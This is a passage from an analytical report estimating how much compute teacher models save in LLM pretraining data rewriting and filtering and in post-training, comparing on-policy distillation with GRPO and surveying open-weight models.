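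Some of that speed-up may come from selection rather than rewriting, because DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality, while RedPajama's pages were selected much less strictly. A smaller set of experiments separates the two effects better. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. In the first four rows of the table, half of those tokens were selected web pages, and only the other half differed between rows.

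| Other half of the training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same selected pages again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality pages | 45.6% |
| Low-quality pages, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The selected pages, rewritten | 49.2% |
| *BeyondWeb*'s full method | 50.4% |

Rewriting improved accuracy by 3.0 points when the source pages were poor and by 3.7 points when they were good. Starting from better pages added only another 0.6 points. In this experiment, at least, most of the gain came from the rewriting.

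Web pages also rarely look like the questions and answers in benchmarks, so rewriting might help mainly by changing their style. *BeyondWeb* tested this without a rewriter by raising the share of naturally conversational pages, such as forum answers, from about 4% to 50%. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, with nearly all of the gain reached at a 20% share. Matching the style of the benchmarks therefore explains only a small part of the benefit of rewriting.

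### Choosing which pages to keep

A teacher model's influence is easiest to overlook when the teacher only helps filter the data, because the text that remains is still as people wrote it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building FineWeb with only simple tools, then filtering it with a teacher model's help to make FineWeb-Edu.

FineWeb compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of one old web crawl to find 16 candidate filtering rules. It tested the rules by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, and kept three. One of them removes any page on which at most 12% of lines end with a punctuation mark. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

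Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, for nanochat. To create it, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a classifier on those ratings, and kept every page the classifier scored at 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

After training on 350 billion tokens, the same model scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The average over all the benchmarks rose by only about 2%.

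These results allow a rough estimate of a teacher factor. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the one trained on FineWeb finished at 33% after 350 billion. Because both models are the same size, FineWeb-Edu reduced training compute by a factor of about 9. The reduction would be smaller if the FineWeb model had levelled off near 33% well before the end.

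The teacher's own costs bring the factor down. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, the costs in hours on one Nvidia H100 would be roughly:

| | Without the teacher | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 2,500 | 270 |
| Running the classifier | 0 | 175 |
| Rating pages with Llama 3 70B | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 2,500 | 490 |

The classifier took 6,000 hours to score all of FineWeb, but finding 38 billion tokens of educational text requires only about 3% of that work. The estimated cost of the ratings is based on about 1,000 tokens per page. With these figures, the teacher factor is about 5, but it would rise back towards 9 if many students shared the filtered data.

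Even 5 is probably too high, because FineWeb isn't the best dataset a developer could make without a teacher. A developer could filter pages with a classifier trained on text that people have chosen. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to recognise text like that in Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nobody knows how much of the saving such a classifier would have given in this experiment.

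The factor also depends heavily on the test. Penedo and colleagues measured how well the two models predicted different kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but the FineWeb model generally did better on broad collections of web pages and on social media, so the filter saved nothing there. Millidge similarly expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that.

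In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison of filters. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text from before 2023, when chatbot output was still rare, and fixed the training recipe so that only the data varied. They tried ranking pages by how likely other pages were to link to them, asking a language model whether a page was helpful, and using several kinds of classifier. The best filter was one of the simplest, a classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

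The classifier's examples of good text mattered more than its design. Li and colleagues combined popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by a teacher model, GPT-4. This combination worked better than conventional examples such as Wikipedia articles. This result doesn't show how much GPT-4 contributed, because people wrote the forum posts and both sources consist of clear answers to questions. Measuring GPT-4's contribution would require another classifier that used only the forum posts as examples of good text.

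Changing the details of the filter moved the MMLU score of models with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 280 billion tokens, from 35% to 44%. With the best dataset and 2.6 trillion tokens, a model of this size scored 64%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. According to Penedo and colleagues, Meta also filtered Llama 3's data with a classifier trained on a model's ratings, so the 6.6 isn't a teacher factor.

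Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data. Paying people to rate pages may therefore be a poor replacement for a teacher. Collecting text that people wrote to explain something looks more promising.

### How strong the teacher has to be

Any competent rewriter provides most of the benefit of rewriting training text. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters as rewriters. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the smallest model, but the largest brought no further improvement, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

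*BeyondWeb* found a similar pattern at smaller sizes. Students reached 47.3% with a rewriter of 1 billion parameters, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion, against a baseline of 45.5%. The 3-billion-parameter rewriter gave about 90% of the largest one's gain. A rewriter's ability also didn't predict how useful its text would be. Among four rewriters from different developers, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training data.

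A plausible explanation is that the web page already contains the knowledge and the rewriter only has to present it well. Filtering may be similar. Penedo and colleagues told Llama 3 70B to look for grade-school and middle-school level material. A much smaller model could probably make that judgement, although they didn't test one.

If this holds for commercial models, frontier teachers add almost nothing to the teacher factor through rewriting. A developer who lost access to them could continue with small open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. The teacher factor could still grow, because developers can find better ways to use the same rewriters. Training on *BeyondWeb*'s data took 2.7 times fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy as training on a set of rewritten pages from Nvidia. This improvement counts towards the teacher share, since a developer without a teacher couldn't use it,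 but it doesn't depend on progress at the frontier.

A frontier teacher is more likely to matter for textbooks, because the knowledge in them has to come from the model that writes them. A model with only 7 billion parameters wrote the textbooks in Kang and colleagues' experiments, so the poor results may not show how well textbooks by a better model would work. Microsoft trained its early Phi models partly on textbook-style text written by another model, and they did very well for their size, but that doesn't show how much the other model's strength mattered. *BeyondWeb* provides some evidence against a large effect. Students trained partly on textbooks by Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open-weight model, averaged 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for students trained on plain summaries by a model with 8 billion parameters.

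None of these experiments tried a frontier model as the rewriter, and the tests of rewriter size were very small. Kang and colleagues trained students with 1 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, and *BeyondWeb* used 20 billion tokens, so no run took much more than 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took several thousand times as much. Small students may be unable to benefit from better text, and the benchmarks were mostly easy. *BeyondWeb* warns that larger rewriters might do better on more demanding tests.

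Li and colleagues ran the largest experiments that compared datasets under a fixed recipe, at about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Their 2.6-trillion-token run used about ten times more compute, but they didn't train a matching model on unfiltered text. Across their smaller runs, the ranking of datasets changed little with scale. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 3 billion. That is a good reason to expect a better filter to remain better in a larger model, but the size of the gain could still change. For rewritten text, Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that synthetic data becomes less favourable as models grow, which would make the teacher factor smaller for large students than for the ones they tested.

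## Post-training experiments: learning from a teacher or from trial and error

Most of the public argument about distillation concerns post-training, when a pretrained model learns to reason, write code and follow instructions. At this stage, developers can use reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead of a teacher, so that the model learns by trial and error. Researchers can therefore train one copy of a pretrained model on a teacher's signal and another by trial and error, then compare the resources each requires to reach the same score.

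GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common algorithm for the second copy. The model answers each problem several times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A teacher can still help by writing out a full solution or scoring every token of the student's failed attempt. This is the main reason to expect teachers to save compute, especially on hard problems.

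### The case for teachers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller students, made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on examples R1 generated. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
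| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student uses about 2.6 times less compute per token than R1 and scores 3 points lower on MATH, 10 lower on AIME and 12 lower on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

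Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for these scores several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. He finds the size of the difference suspicious, and guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is only several-fold. One plausible reason for the difference is that MATH mostly tests technique, which R1's worked examples demonstrate, while GPQA Diamond also requires scientific knowledge that a small model lacks the capacity to store.

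Ho's comparison attributes to the teacher everything the students gained by learning to reason. But a Qwen2.5 model that learned to reason by trial and error would also need less pretraining compute for the same MATH score. The teacher's contribution is the part of the saving that trial and error couldn't have provided at the same cost.

Thinking Machines, the company behind the Inkling model, reported in 2025 that on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning. It put the gain in compute efficiency at 50 to 100 times. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 all include the method in their post-training, and that their developers report significant improvements.

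Evidence that the method uses less compute than reinforcement learning is much scarcer. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) surveyed 406 papers on on-policy distillation posted between October 2025 and August 2026. In 170 of them, the teacher was a separate model at least as large as the student. Seventy of those ran GRPO as a comparison, three claimed that distillation used less compute, and none of the three counted FLOP. The survey may contain some errors because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the papers, though it had to support its classifications with quotations. Still, the counts suggest that this widely repeated claim had hardly been tested.

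### What a teacher adds to the bill

Liu and colleagues count the operations behind each token that the student generates in training. Let N be the number of parameters in the student and M the number in the teacher. Writing a token takes 2N FLOP, calculating its probability again takes another 2N, and updating the student takes 6N. On-policy distillation needs all of this, and the teacher also has to read the token, which takes 2M:

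GRPO: 10N per token

On-policy distillation: 10N + 2M per token

For a student with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training method | Billion FLOP per token | Relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17 | 1× |
| Teacher with 4 billion parameters | 25 | 1.5× |
| Teacher with 8 billion | 33 | 1.9× |
| Teacher with 32 billion | 81 | 4.8× |

With the largest teacher, the student has to learn 4.8 times as much from each token for distillation to break even. This requirement falls as the student grows, and with a teacher of its own size, the student has to learn only 20% more from each token.

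FLOP and GPU-hours, the time that chips spend on the work, can give different answers. A model uses about as many operations to read a token as to write one, but it can read a whole answer at once and must write tokens one after another. Reading is therefore much faster, so the teacher's extra computation looks smaller in GPU-hours than in FLOP. Liu and colleagues prefer FLOP because GPU-hours depend on the hardware and on how well the software is written. That is a good reason to use FLOP in a scientific comparison, but developers pay for GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues also point out that several papers claiming that distillation saves GPU-hours gave GRPO eight attempts per problem and distillation one, or didn't report the number. They add that Lee and colleagues found distillation slower than GRPO in wall-clock time too.

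### External teachers against GRPO

The students in the main experiments are Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which have only been pretrained. Their teachers are finished Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Both methods train the same student on the same problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The score is the average accuracy on two years of AIME and on AMC, an easier competition. The training data contains none of these test problems.

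Students generally scored lower when they learned from a teacher than when they learned by trial and error with GRPO. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, GRPO gave higher scores than any of the three teachers at every compute budget, even though the runs with teachers eventually used 1.4 to 4.7 times as much compute. A larger teacher increased the compute used without raising the student's score. The 8-billion-parameter student reached 40.1% with GRPO after 27.9 EFLOP (one EFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP). With teachers whose own scores were 76.9% and 81.3%, it ended at 37 to 38% after 65 to 100 EFLOP.

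GRPO's advantage over learning from a teacher was larger on code. A student with 4 billion parameters reached 46.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 0.6 EFLOP of GRPO. When the student learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher instead, it peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 EFLOP. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 28.7% after 68.7 EFLOP, more than a hundred times GRPO's compute.

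These results are surprising because the teacher provides feedback on every token, while GRPO provides a single score for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues checked whether the training problems were too easy to need a teacher. They had the 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher attempt each problem 32 times, sorted the problems into eight groups by the two success rates, and trained separate students on 442 problems from each group. Even in the group where the student had never solved the problems and the teacher solved them more than 60% of the time, GRPO led to better results on new problems of the same kind than learning from the teacher did.

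GRPO can learn from problems that the student failed in all 32 attempts, but only if the student has some chance of solving them. With 200 training steps, 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each, the student makes about 230 attempts at every problem in the group. If its chance of success is 1%, it has about a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but it will probably succeed once or twice during training.

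The results were less one-sided on the separate competition problems. In the three groups where the teacher did worst, students with 4- and 8-billion-parameter teachers scored higher than those trained with GRPO. Students with teachers scored between 15% and 18% whichever group they had trained on, while GRPO's results ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%. The students with teachers seem to have learned reasoning habits that didn't depend on the problems they trained on.

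Students trained only on code show the same thing more clearly. The student with the 32-billion-parameter teacher did badly on code but reached 33 to 34% on the mathematics tests, matching GRPO trained directly on mathematics. GRPO trained only on code reached just 21 to 25% in mathematics. Comparing the methods only on the subject used for training will therefore understate what a teacher provides, which matters to anyone who wants a model with many abilities.

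Students with external teachers also lost the ability to end their answers. Within nine training steps, the average response of a 4-billion-parameter student grew to more than 7,000 tokens, close to the limit of 7,168. After training, 98% of its test answers ran to nearly the maximum length and 64% contained text repeated in a loop. Some students in other runs answered English questions partly in Chinese. On mathematics tests, the student wrote about 30,000 tokens per answer, compared with 11,000 for the same student trained with GRPO. At the same price per token, each answer would cost 2.7 times as much, so this kind of teaching can raise the cost of using a model as well as training it.

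Such a severe failure could suggest a problem with the set-up. Raising the token limit from 7,168 to 16,384 didn't help, although the teachers need 12,000 to 13,000 tokens for such problems and the student would rarely have reached the point where a teacher would finish under the lower limit. Liu and colleagues also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the formula for comparing probabilities. They then repeated the experiment in Thinking Machines' training software with a newer 9-billion-parameter student and a teacher of the same size. In that run, GRPO had reached 54% on AIME after 40 steps, and distillation 1%.

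Niu and colleagues did get on-policy distillation to work with external teachers. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 400,000 worked answers. Qwen3-8B then scored the student's attempts at 20,000 more problems, and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 38.5% to 44.4%. This contradicts any general claim that external teachers ruin their students, but not the finding that trial and error is cheaper, because there was no GRPO run for comparison. The two teams used different learning rates, student families and training data, and nobody has established which difference mattered.

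### One attempt instead of eight

Giving both methods eight attempts per problem keeps the experiment simple but biases the comparison, because only GRPO needs more than one. With a single attempt, GRPO's reward equals the average and the advantage is always zero, whereas a teacher can still score the attempt. A fair estimate of the teacher factor therefore lets each method use its best recipe.

When Liu and colleagues cut the number of attempts to one and trained on more problems, learning from an external teacher produced higher mathematics scores than GRPO at equal compute. A 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher reached 47.7%, while the best GRPO result for that student was 38.8%. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 50.6%, about ten points above GRPO. The teacher factor for mathematics alone was therefore above 1, and it may have been far above 1 for a score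 such as 45%, which GRPO didn't reach in these runs.

The advantage didn't carry over to other subjects. On code, students with one attempt per problem stopped at 32 to 36%, more than ten points below GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, the advantage of learning from a teacher disappeared in mathematics too. With four subjects, the student's mathematics score started at 18.9%, fell to 7.2%, rose to 37.7% and ended at 0.3%.

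It is also unclear whether the single attempt per problem helped. To keep the total number of attempts the same, Liu and colleagues updated the student eight times as often. On code, they tested one attempt per problem with and without the more frequent updates, and it beat eight attempts only with them. Frequent updates may help GRPO as well. With the number of problems held fixed, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's GRPO score rose from 19.5 to 24.0% when the batch size was cut from 256 problems to 64. Still smaller batches might therefore narrow GRPO's gap in mathematics, but GRPO would have to gain about nine points to close it.

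### The student's own checkpoint as the teacher

Liu and colleagues found a gain as large as the one Thinking Machines claimed, but with a different type of teacher. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student with GRPO, then used the trained model as the teacher and distilled it into a fresh copy of the original student. The table gives the compute needed to reach about 34% in mathematics. The last column adds the compute used to train the teacher. For Qwen3-8B, that figure comes from the Lenovo study.

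| Training method | Attempts per problem | EFLOP | EFLOP with the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Own GRPO checkpoint as teacher | 8 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Own GRPO checkpoint as teacher | 1 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B as teacher | 8 | 27.2 | 1.7 million |

The 50-fold saving is the ratio of 10.1 to 0.2. It applies if the teacher already exists, but then the developer already has a model of the same size with the same score and has no reason to make another. Including the teacher's training, the total for learning from a teacher is 2% higher than for GRPO alone.

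The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter student, for code and for another family of models. With the open model Olmo-3-7B, the student outperformed its teacher, scoring 51% to the teacher's 40%. Liu and colleagues can't explain why. If others confirm the result, distilling a trained model back into the version it started from could be worth doing for the higher score alone.

The two types of teacher may give different results because of how far the student's parameters have to move. GRPO barely changes a model's parameters. Liu and colleagues measured a distance of 1.3 from the base model to its GRPO-trained version, and 162 from the base model to the finished Qwen3-4B. A student that learned from Qwen3-4B for 200 steps moved only 3.8, so it can't have covered more than about 2% of the distance. If on-policy distillation always moves the student this little, the student can reach a teacher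 whose parameters are close to its own, but not a finished model from elsewhere. This mechanism is plausible, but the measurements show only a correlation, and models can behave the same way without having identical parameters.

Teachers that started out as copies of the student can still save developers compute. To make one model good at both mathematics and code, a company can train it on the two subjects together with GRPO, or train a specialist for each and then distil both into a fresh copy. In Liu and colleagues' test, the two specialists took 10.7 EFLOP and merging them took another 0.55. The merged model matched joint training with 42% less compute in total (a factor of 1.7). With four subjects, the saving was 32% (a factor of 1.5).

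Here a teacher saves compute even when the compute used to train it is counted in full. Busbridge and colleagues found that this never happened in pretraining with a single student. The difference is probably that each specialist learns only one subject, under settings that suit it, and the student then learns from all of them, so no single run has to produce every result. DeepSeek-V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models all combine specialists in this way. A gain of 1.5× to 1.7× counts toward the teacher factor, but it doesn't depend on access to anybody else's model, because the developer trains the teachers through its own trial and error.

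All of these runs were tiny. GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter student took 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/60,000 of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B from scratch. At that scale, even eliminating post-training compute would reduce the total by less than 0.01%. Savings in post-training matter for the total only when developers spend heavily on it, as the leading American firms now do, and nobody has published a comparison at that scale. For other developers, a teacher matters if it gets the student to a score it couldn't otherwise reach.

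### Worked answers first, then practice

The R1 students learned from written answers rather than token scores. Liu and colleagues didn't compare written answers with GRPO directly, but they trained some students on written answers before the main experiments, and this preparation was more effective than anything they later did to the base models. They trained the 4-billion-parameter base model on 384,000 examples from OpenThoughts, an open collection of problems with worked answers by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model. The student's mathematics score rose from 18.9% to 53.4%. GRPO from the same starting point reached at most 38.8%.

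The worked answers also took much more compute than GRPO, which had reached 33.9% with only 10 EFLOP. Each example could be up to 16,384 tokens long. If all of them had been, training the student would have taken about 150 EFLOP, and QwQ-32B would have needed about 400 EFLOP to write the answers. The real figures must be lower. The worked answers led to a higher score, but these runs can't be used to calculate a teacher factor because they don't show whether GRPO would have reached 53% with ten or fifty times as much compute. However, anybody can download OpenThoughts, so the next developer doesn't need to spend compute on writing the answers.

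The result depended heavily on the learning rate. With the same examples, the student reached only 29.0% at a rate ten times lower and fell to 0.8% at a rate ten times higher. A researcher who tried only one rate could have concluded that the teacher helped a great deal or that it did harm. The student with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 20.8% even at the best rate, up from 11.1%. The smallest of the R1 students also gained the least on hard problems.

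Starting from the prepared 4-billion-parameter student, GRPO raised the score from 51.0 to 57.7% within about 40 EFLOP (the scores differ a little between tests), while on-policy distillation from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B lowered it to about 36%. The best recipe in these experiments was therefore training on a teacher's written answers, followed by trial and error. This fits Nathan Lambert's view, cited by Epoch AI, that a model needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well in many settings. The result also suggests that teachers and reinforcement learning partly strengthen each other's effects.

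Niu and colleagues compared two ways of training a student model with Qwen3-8B as the teacher: on the teacher's written answers, or on its scores for the student's own tokens (on-policy distillation). Starting from a student already trained on 400,000 worked answers, they used 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of on-policy distillation to reach 44.4% on AIME. They estimate that training on more written answers instead would have taken 1.17 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 24 times as much. Both figures for the teacher's compute look about five times too high by the usual count of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but correcting them would only change the ratio to about 25.

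The extrapolation is a bigger source of uncertainty. Niu and colleagues never trained on the extra answers. They drew a line through the scores after 200,000 and 400,000 examples and estimated that it would reach 44.4% after another 482,000. Two scores on a 30-problem test can't fix a line very precisely. The order of training may also matter, since token scores could be so effective here because the written answers had already brought the student close to its teacher's way of reasoning. Niu and colleagues' compute figures also imply one attempt per problem, the only setting in which Liu and colleagues found an advantage to using an external teacher.

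Differences in setup explain much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results. Thinking Machines' large factor matches what Liu and colleagues found with a student's own checkpoint when they left out the cost of producing that checkpoint. R1's students learned from written answers, which can change a model much more than token scores can. The losses to GRPO occurred when finished models gave token scores to students that mostly hadn't learned to reason yet. It is still unclear why such scores helped Niu and colleagues' prepared student but damaged the one that Liu and colleagues had prepared in much the same way.

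### A "teacher-free" copy that had teachers

GRPO uses no teacher, but it started from models that had been trained with one. Older Alibaba models generated part of Qwen3's pretraining text. The 4-billion-parameter base model solves 18.9% of the mathematics tests before any post-training, and some of that ability may come from the synthetic text. The Olmo student had been fine-tuned, and Epoch AI notes that the Olmo 3 pipeline included distillation.

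This matters because GRPO can only reinforce what a model sometimes does already. If teacher-written pretraining text makes the first successes more frequent, part of GRPO's efficiency comes from teachers, and a base model trained without such text would need more compute or might fail altogether. These experiments therefore measure what one more teacher adds in post-training. A developer who had never used any teacher could be much worse off than the GRPO results suggest. Testing this would require running GRPO on a base model that is large enough to reason and was trained only on text from before chatbots.

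Other parts of the teacher-free recipe still don't need a teacher, because the mathematics problems come from competitions, the marking is automatic, and software tests check the code. Questions without a checkable answer have no such substitute for a teacher, and all of the comparisons leave them out.

### Does the teacher have to be strong?

When students learned by imitation, stronger teachers usually didn't produce better students. Liu and colleagues trained base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO and had each teach the 4-billion-parameter student. The larger teachers were better at mathematics, but the smallest produced a slightly better student, which reached 35.8%, compared with 34.5% for the 8-billion-parameter teacher's student and 33.0% for the 14-billion one's. Among the finished reasoning models, the 8-billion-parameter model was a better teacher than the 14-billion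 one. Training the teachers further didn't reliably help either. After extra GRPO training, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model briefly lifted its student to 38.7%, but the student then dropped to 26.0%.

Initial agreement between teacher and student was a better predictor. Liu and colleagues compared the two models' 16 most likely tokens at each position in the student's text. The more these lists overlapped at the start of training, the closer the student came to its teacher's score. They tested this on only one student and warn against treating it as a general rule. If it holds more widely, the newest frontier model could be a poor source of token scores for most students. Its owner is also unlikely to share the probabilities.

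Teacher and student don't need to match as closely when the student learns from written answers, and here too the open projects haven't relied on the strongest models available. OpenThoughts used QwQ-32B for all of its answers, although R1, with about 20 times as many parameters, was openly available. Lambert also describes such projects having trouble with stronger teachers.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the outputs of three current commercial teacher models and compared it with a student trained only on questions and final answers. The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

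| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the teachers' worked steps raised the score by about 50 points on the easy problems and by 1 to 5 points on the harder ones, perhaps because 5,000 examples can't make a model this small good at competition mathematics. The three teachers gave similar results, but none was its maker's most capable model, and the experiment included no weak teacher for comparison. The experiment shows that the steps help, but it provides no evidence that a frontier model has to write them.

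Both datasets also include worked solutions written by people. A student trained on those would have been the right comparison for estimating a teacher factor. Without it, the 50 points include both what a teacher adds and what any worked solution would add. For grade-school arithmetic, the human solutions might do nearly as well as a teacher's. For long reasoning, a teacher's solutions would be much harder to replace, since people rarely write down thousands of words of false starts and corrections.

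The clearest sign that a teacher's strength can matter comes from a method that leaves the student's parameters unchanged. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) had the teacher write advice for the student. Small open-weight models attempted programming tasks with and without a reasoning phase. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini then examined the cases where reasoning had changed the outcome, and the larger GPT-5.4 condensed those findings into a short instruction to put before every new task. One such instruction, for predicting program errors, was to check the types of the inputs first.

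With this advice, and without a reasoning phase, the students' accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points across four kinds of task. They also wrote 56% fewer tokens than when reasoning at length. Full reasoning was still more accurate, by 16.8 points for the two Qwen students but only 1.3 points for the two Gemma students. Using OpenAI's models for all 80 instructions cost about $42.

Faisal and colleagues then replaced both teachers with small models that run on a developer's own machine: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. On two of the tasks, they compared the students' accuracy with each set of instructions:

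| Task | Gain with GPT-5.4 teachers | Loss from switching to a small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting program errors | 6.0 points | 4.5 to 6.6 points |
| Working out a program's input | 3.5 points | 3.8 to 11.4 points |

With small teachers, most or all of the benefit disappeared. On the second task, the students did worse with a small teacher's advice than with none. Finding the common cause of dozens of different mistakes seems to require an ability that small models lack, whereas almost any competent model can rewrite a web page or solve a school problem step by step.

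This benefit lies outside the teacher factor for training compute because no training takes place. GPT-5.4 is also so much larger than the replacements that the test can't show whether last year's best open-weight model would have been good enough. The test does suggest that a frontier teacher should matter most when the student's developer needs judgement that no cheaper model has, for example to diagnose failures or design hard new problems, and less when the task is to produce more worked answers of a familiar kind. No published experiment has compared training the same student on a frontier model's answers with training it on those of a one-year-old open-weight model, at equal cost and on problems hard enough to reveal a difference.

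## Released open-weight models and their lag behind the frontier

Controlled experiments use small models and short training runs. Companies release far larger models, and a few developers publish enough detail to show where they used a teacher model. If a released model trained without teachers performed as well as one trained with them, the ratio of their training compute would give a rough teacher factor at commercial scale.

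### Looking for a model without teachers

The best candidates are "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data along with the parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, lists Marin and Apertus as other families of this kind. Fully open models can still depend on teachers. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Ai2 distilled them from a mix of open and closed models. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used OpenThoughts, the collection of worked answers generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

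Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, which excludes most of the web. A poor score could be due to the missing text as easily as to the lack of a teacher model.

Commercial releases from 2026 offer no better control. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says distillation is widely used in the post-training of that year's frontier models. According to Lambert, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. Interconnects describes other developers using their own models as teachers. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a single model on their reasoning, and then applied another round of reinforcement learning. To make GLM-5, Zhipu distilled between stages of its own training.

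A list of training stages can also leave out the teacher. The summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, lists fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning but omits who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples. A month later, Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It isn't publicly known whether any of them were used to train K2.5.

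The closest comparison between developers is among four 32-billion-parameter models. The table uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the figures for Alibaba's two models are derived from Ai2's statements about how much less its own models needed.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Training compute | Known teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | about 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Unclear |
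| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | up to 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Open and closed models |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | about 35 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Older Alibaba models, for some pretraining text |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | November 2025 | 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Open and closed models, including QwQ-32B |

Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports performance similar to Qwen2.5-32B at a third of the training cost. For Olmo 3, Ai2 claims only to have narrowed the gap to Qwen3-32B, using one-sixth as many tokens. All the models in the table, except perhaps Qwen2.5-32B, were trained with some help from other models, so neither pair compares training with a teacher to training without one.

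### What Olmo 3's sixfold saving can show

Epoch AI uses the Olmo 3 figure as evidence of how much distillation could save, but calls it an upper bound because Ai2's pipeline included much besides distillation. In a description quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Ai2 says it used a higher proportion of code and mathematics than in its earlier datasets, removed duplicates extensively and filtered more strictly for quality. Those changes could reduce the number of tokens needed even without a teacher model.

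The comparison can be written as

saving = (T_Olmo / T_Qwen) × (S_Olmo / S_Qwen)

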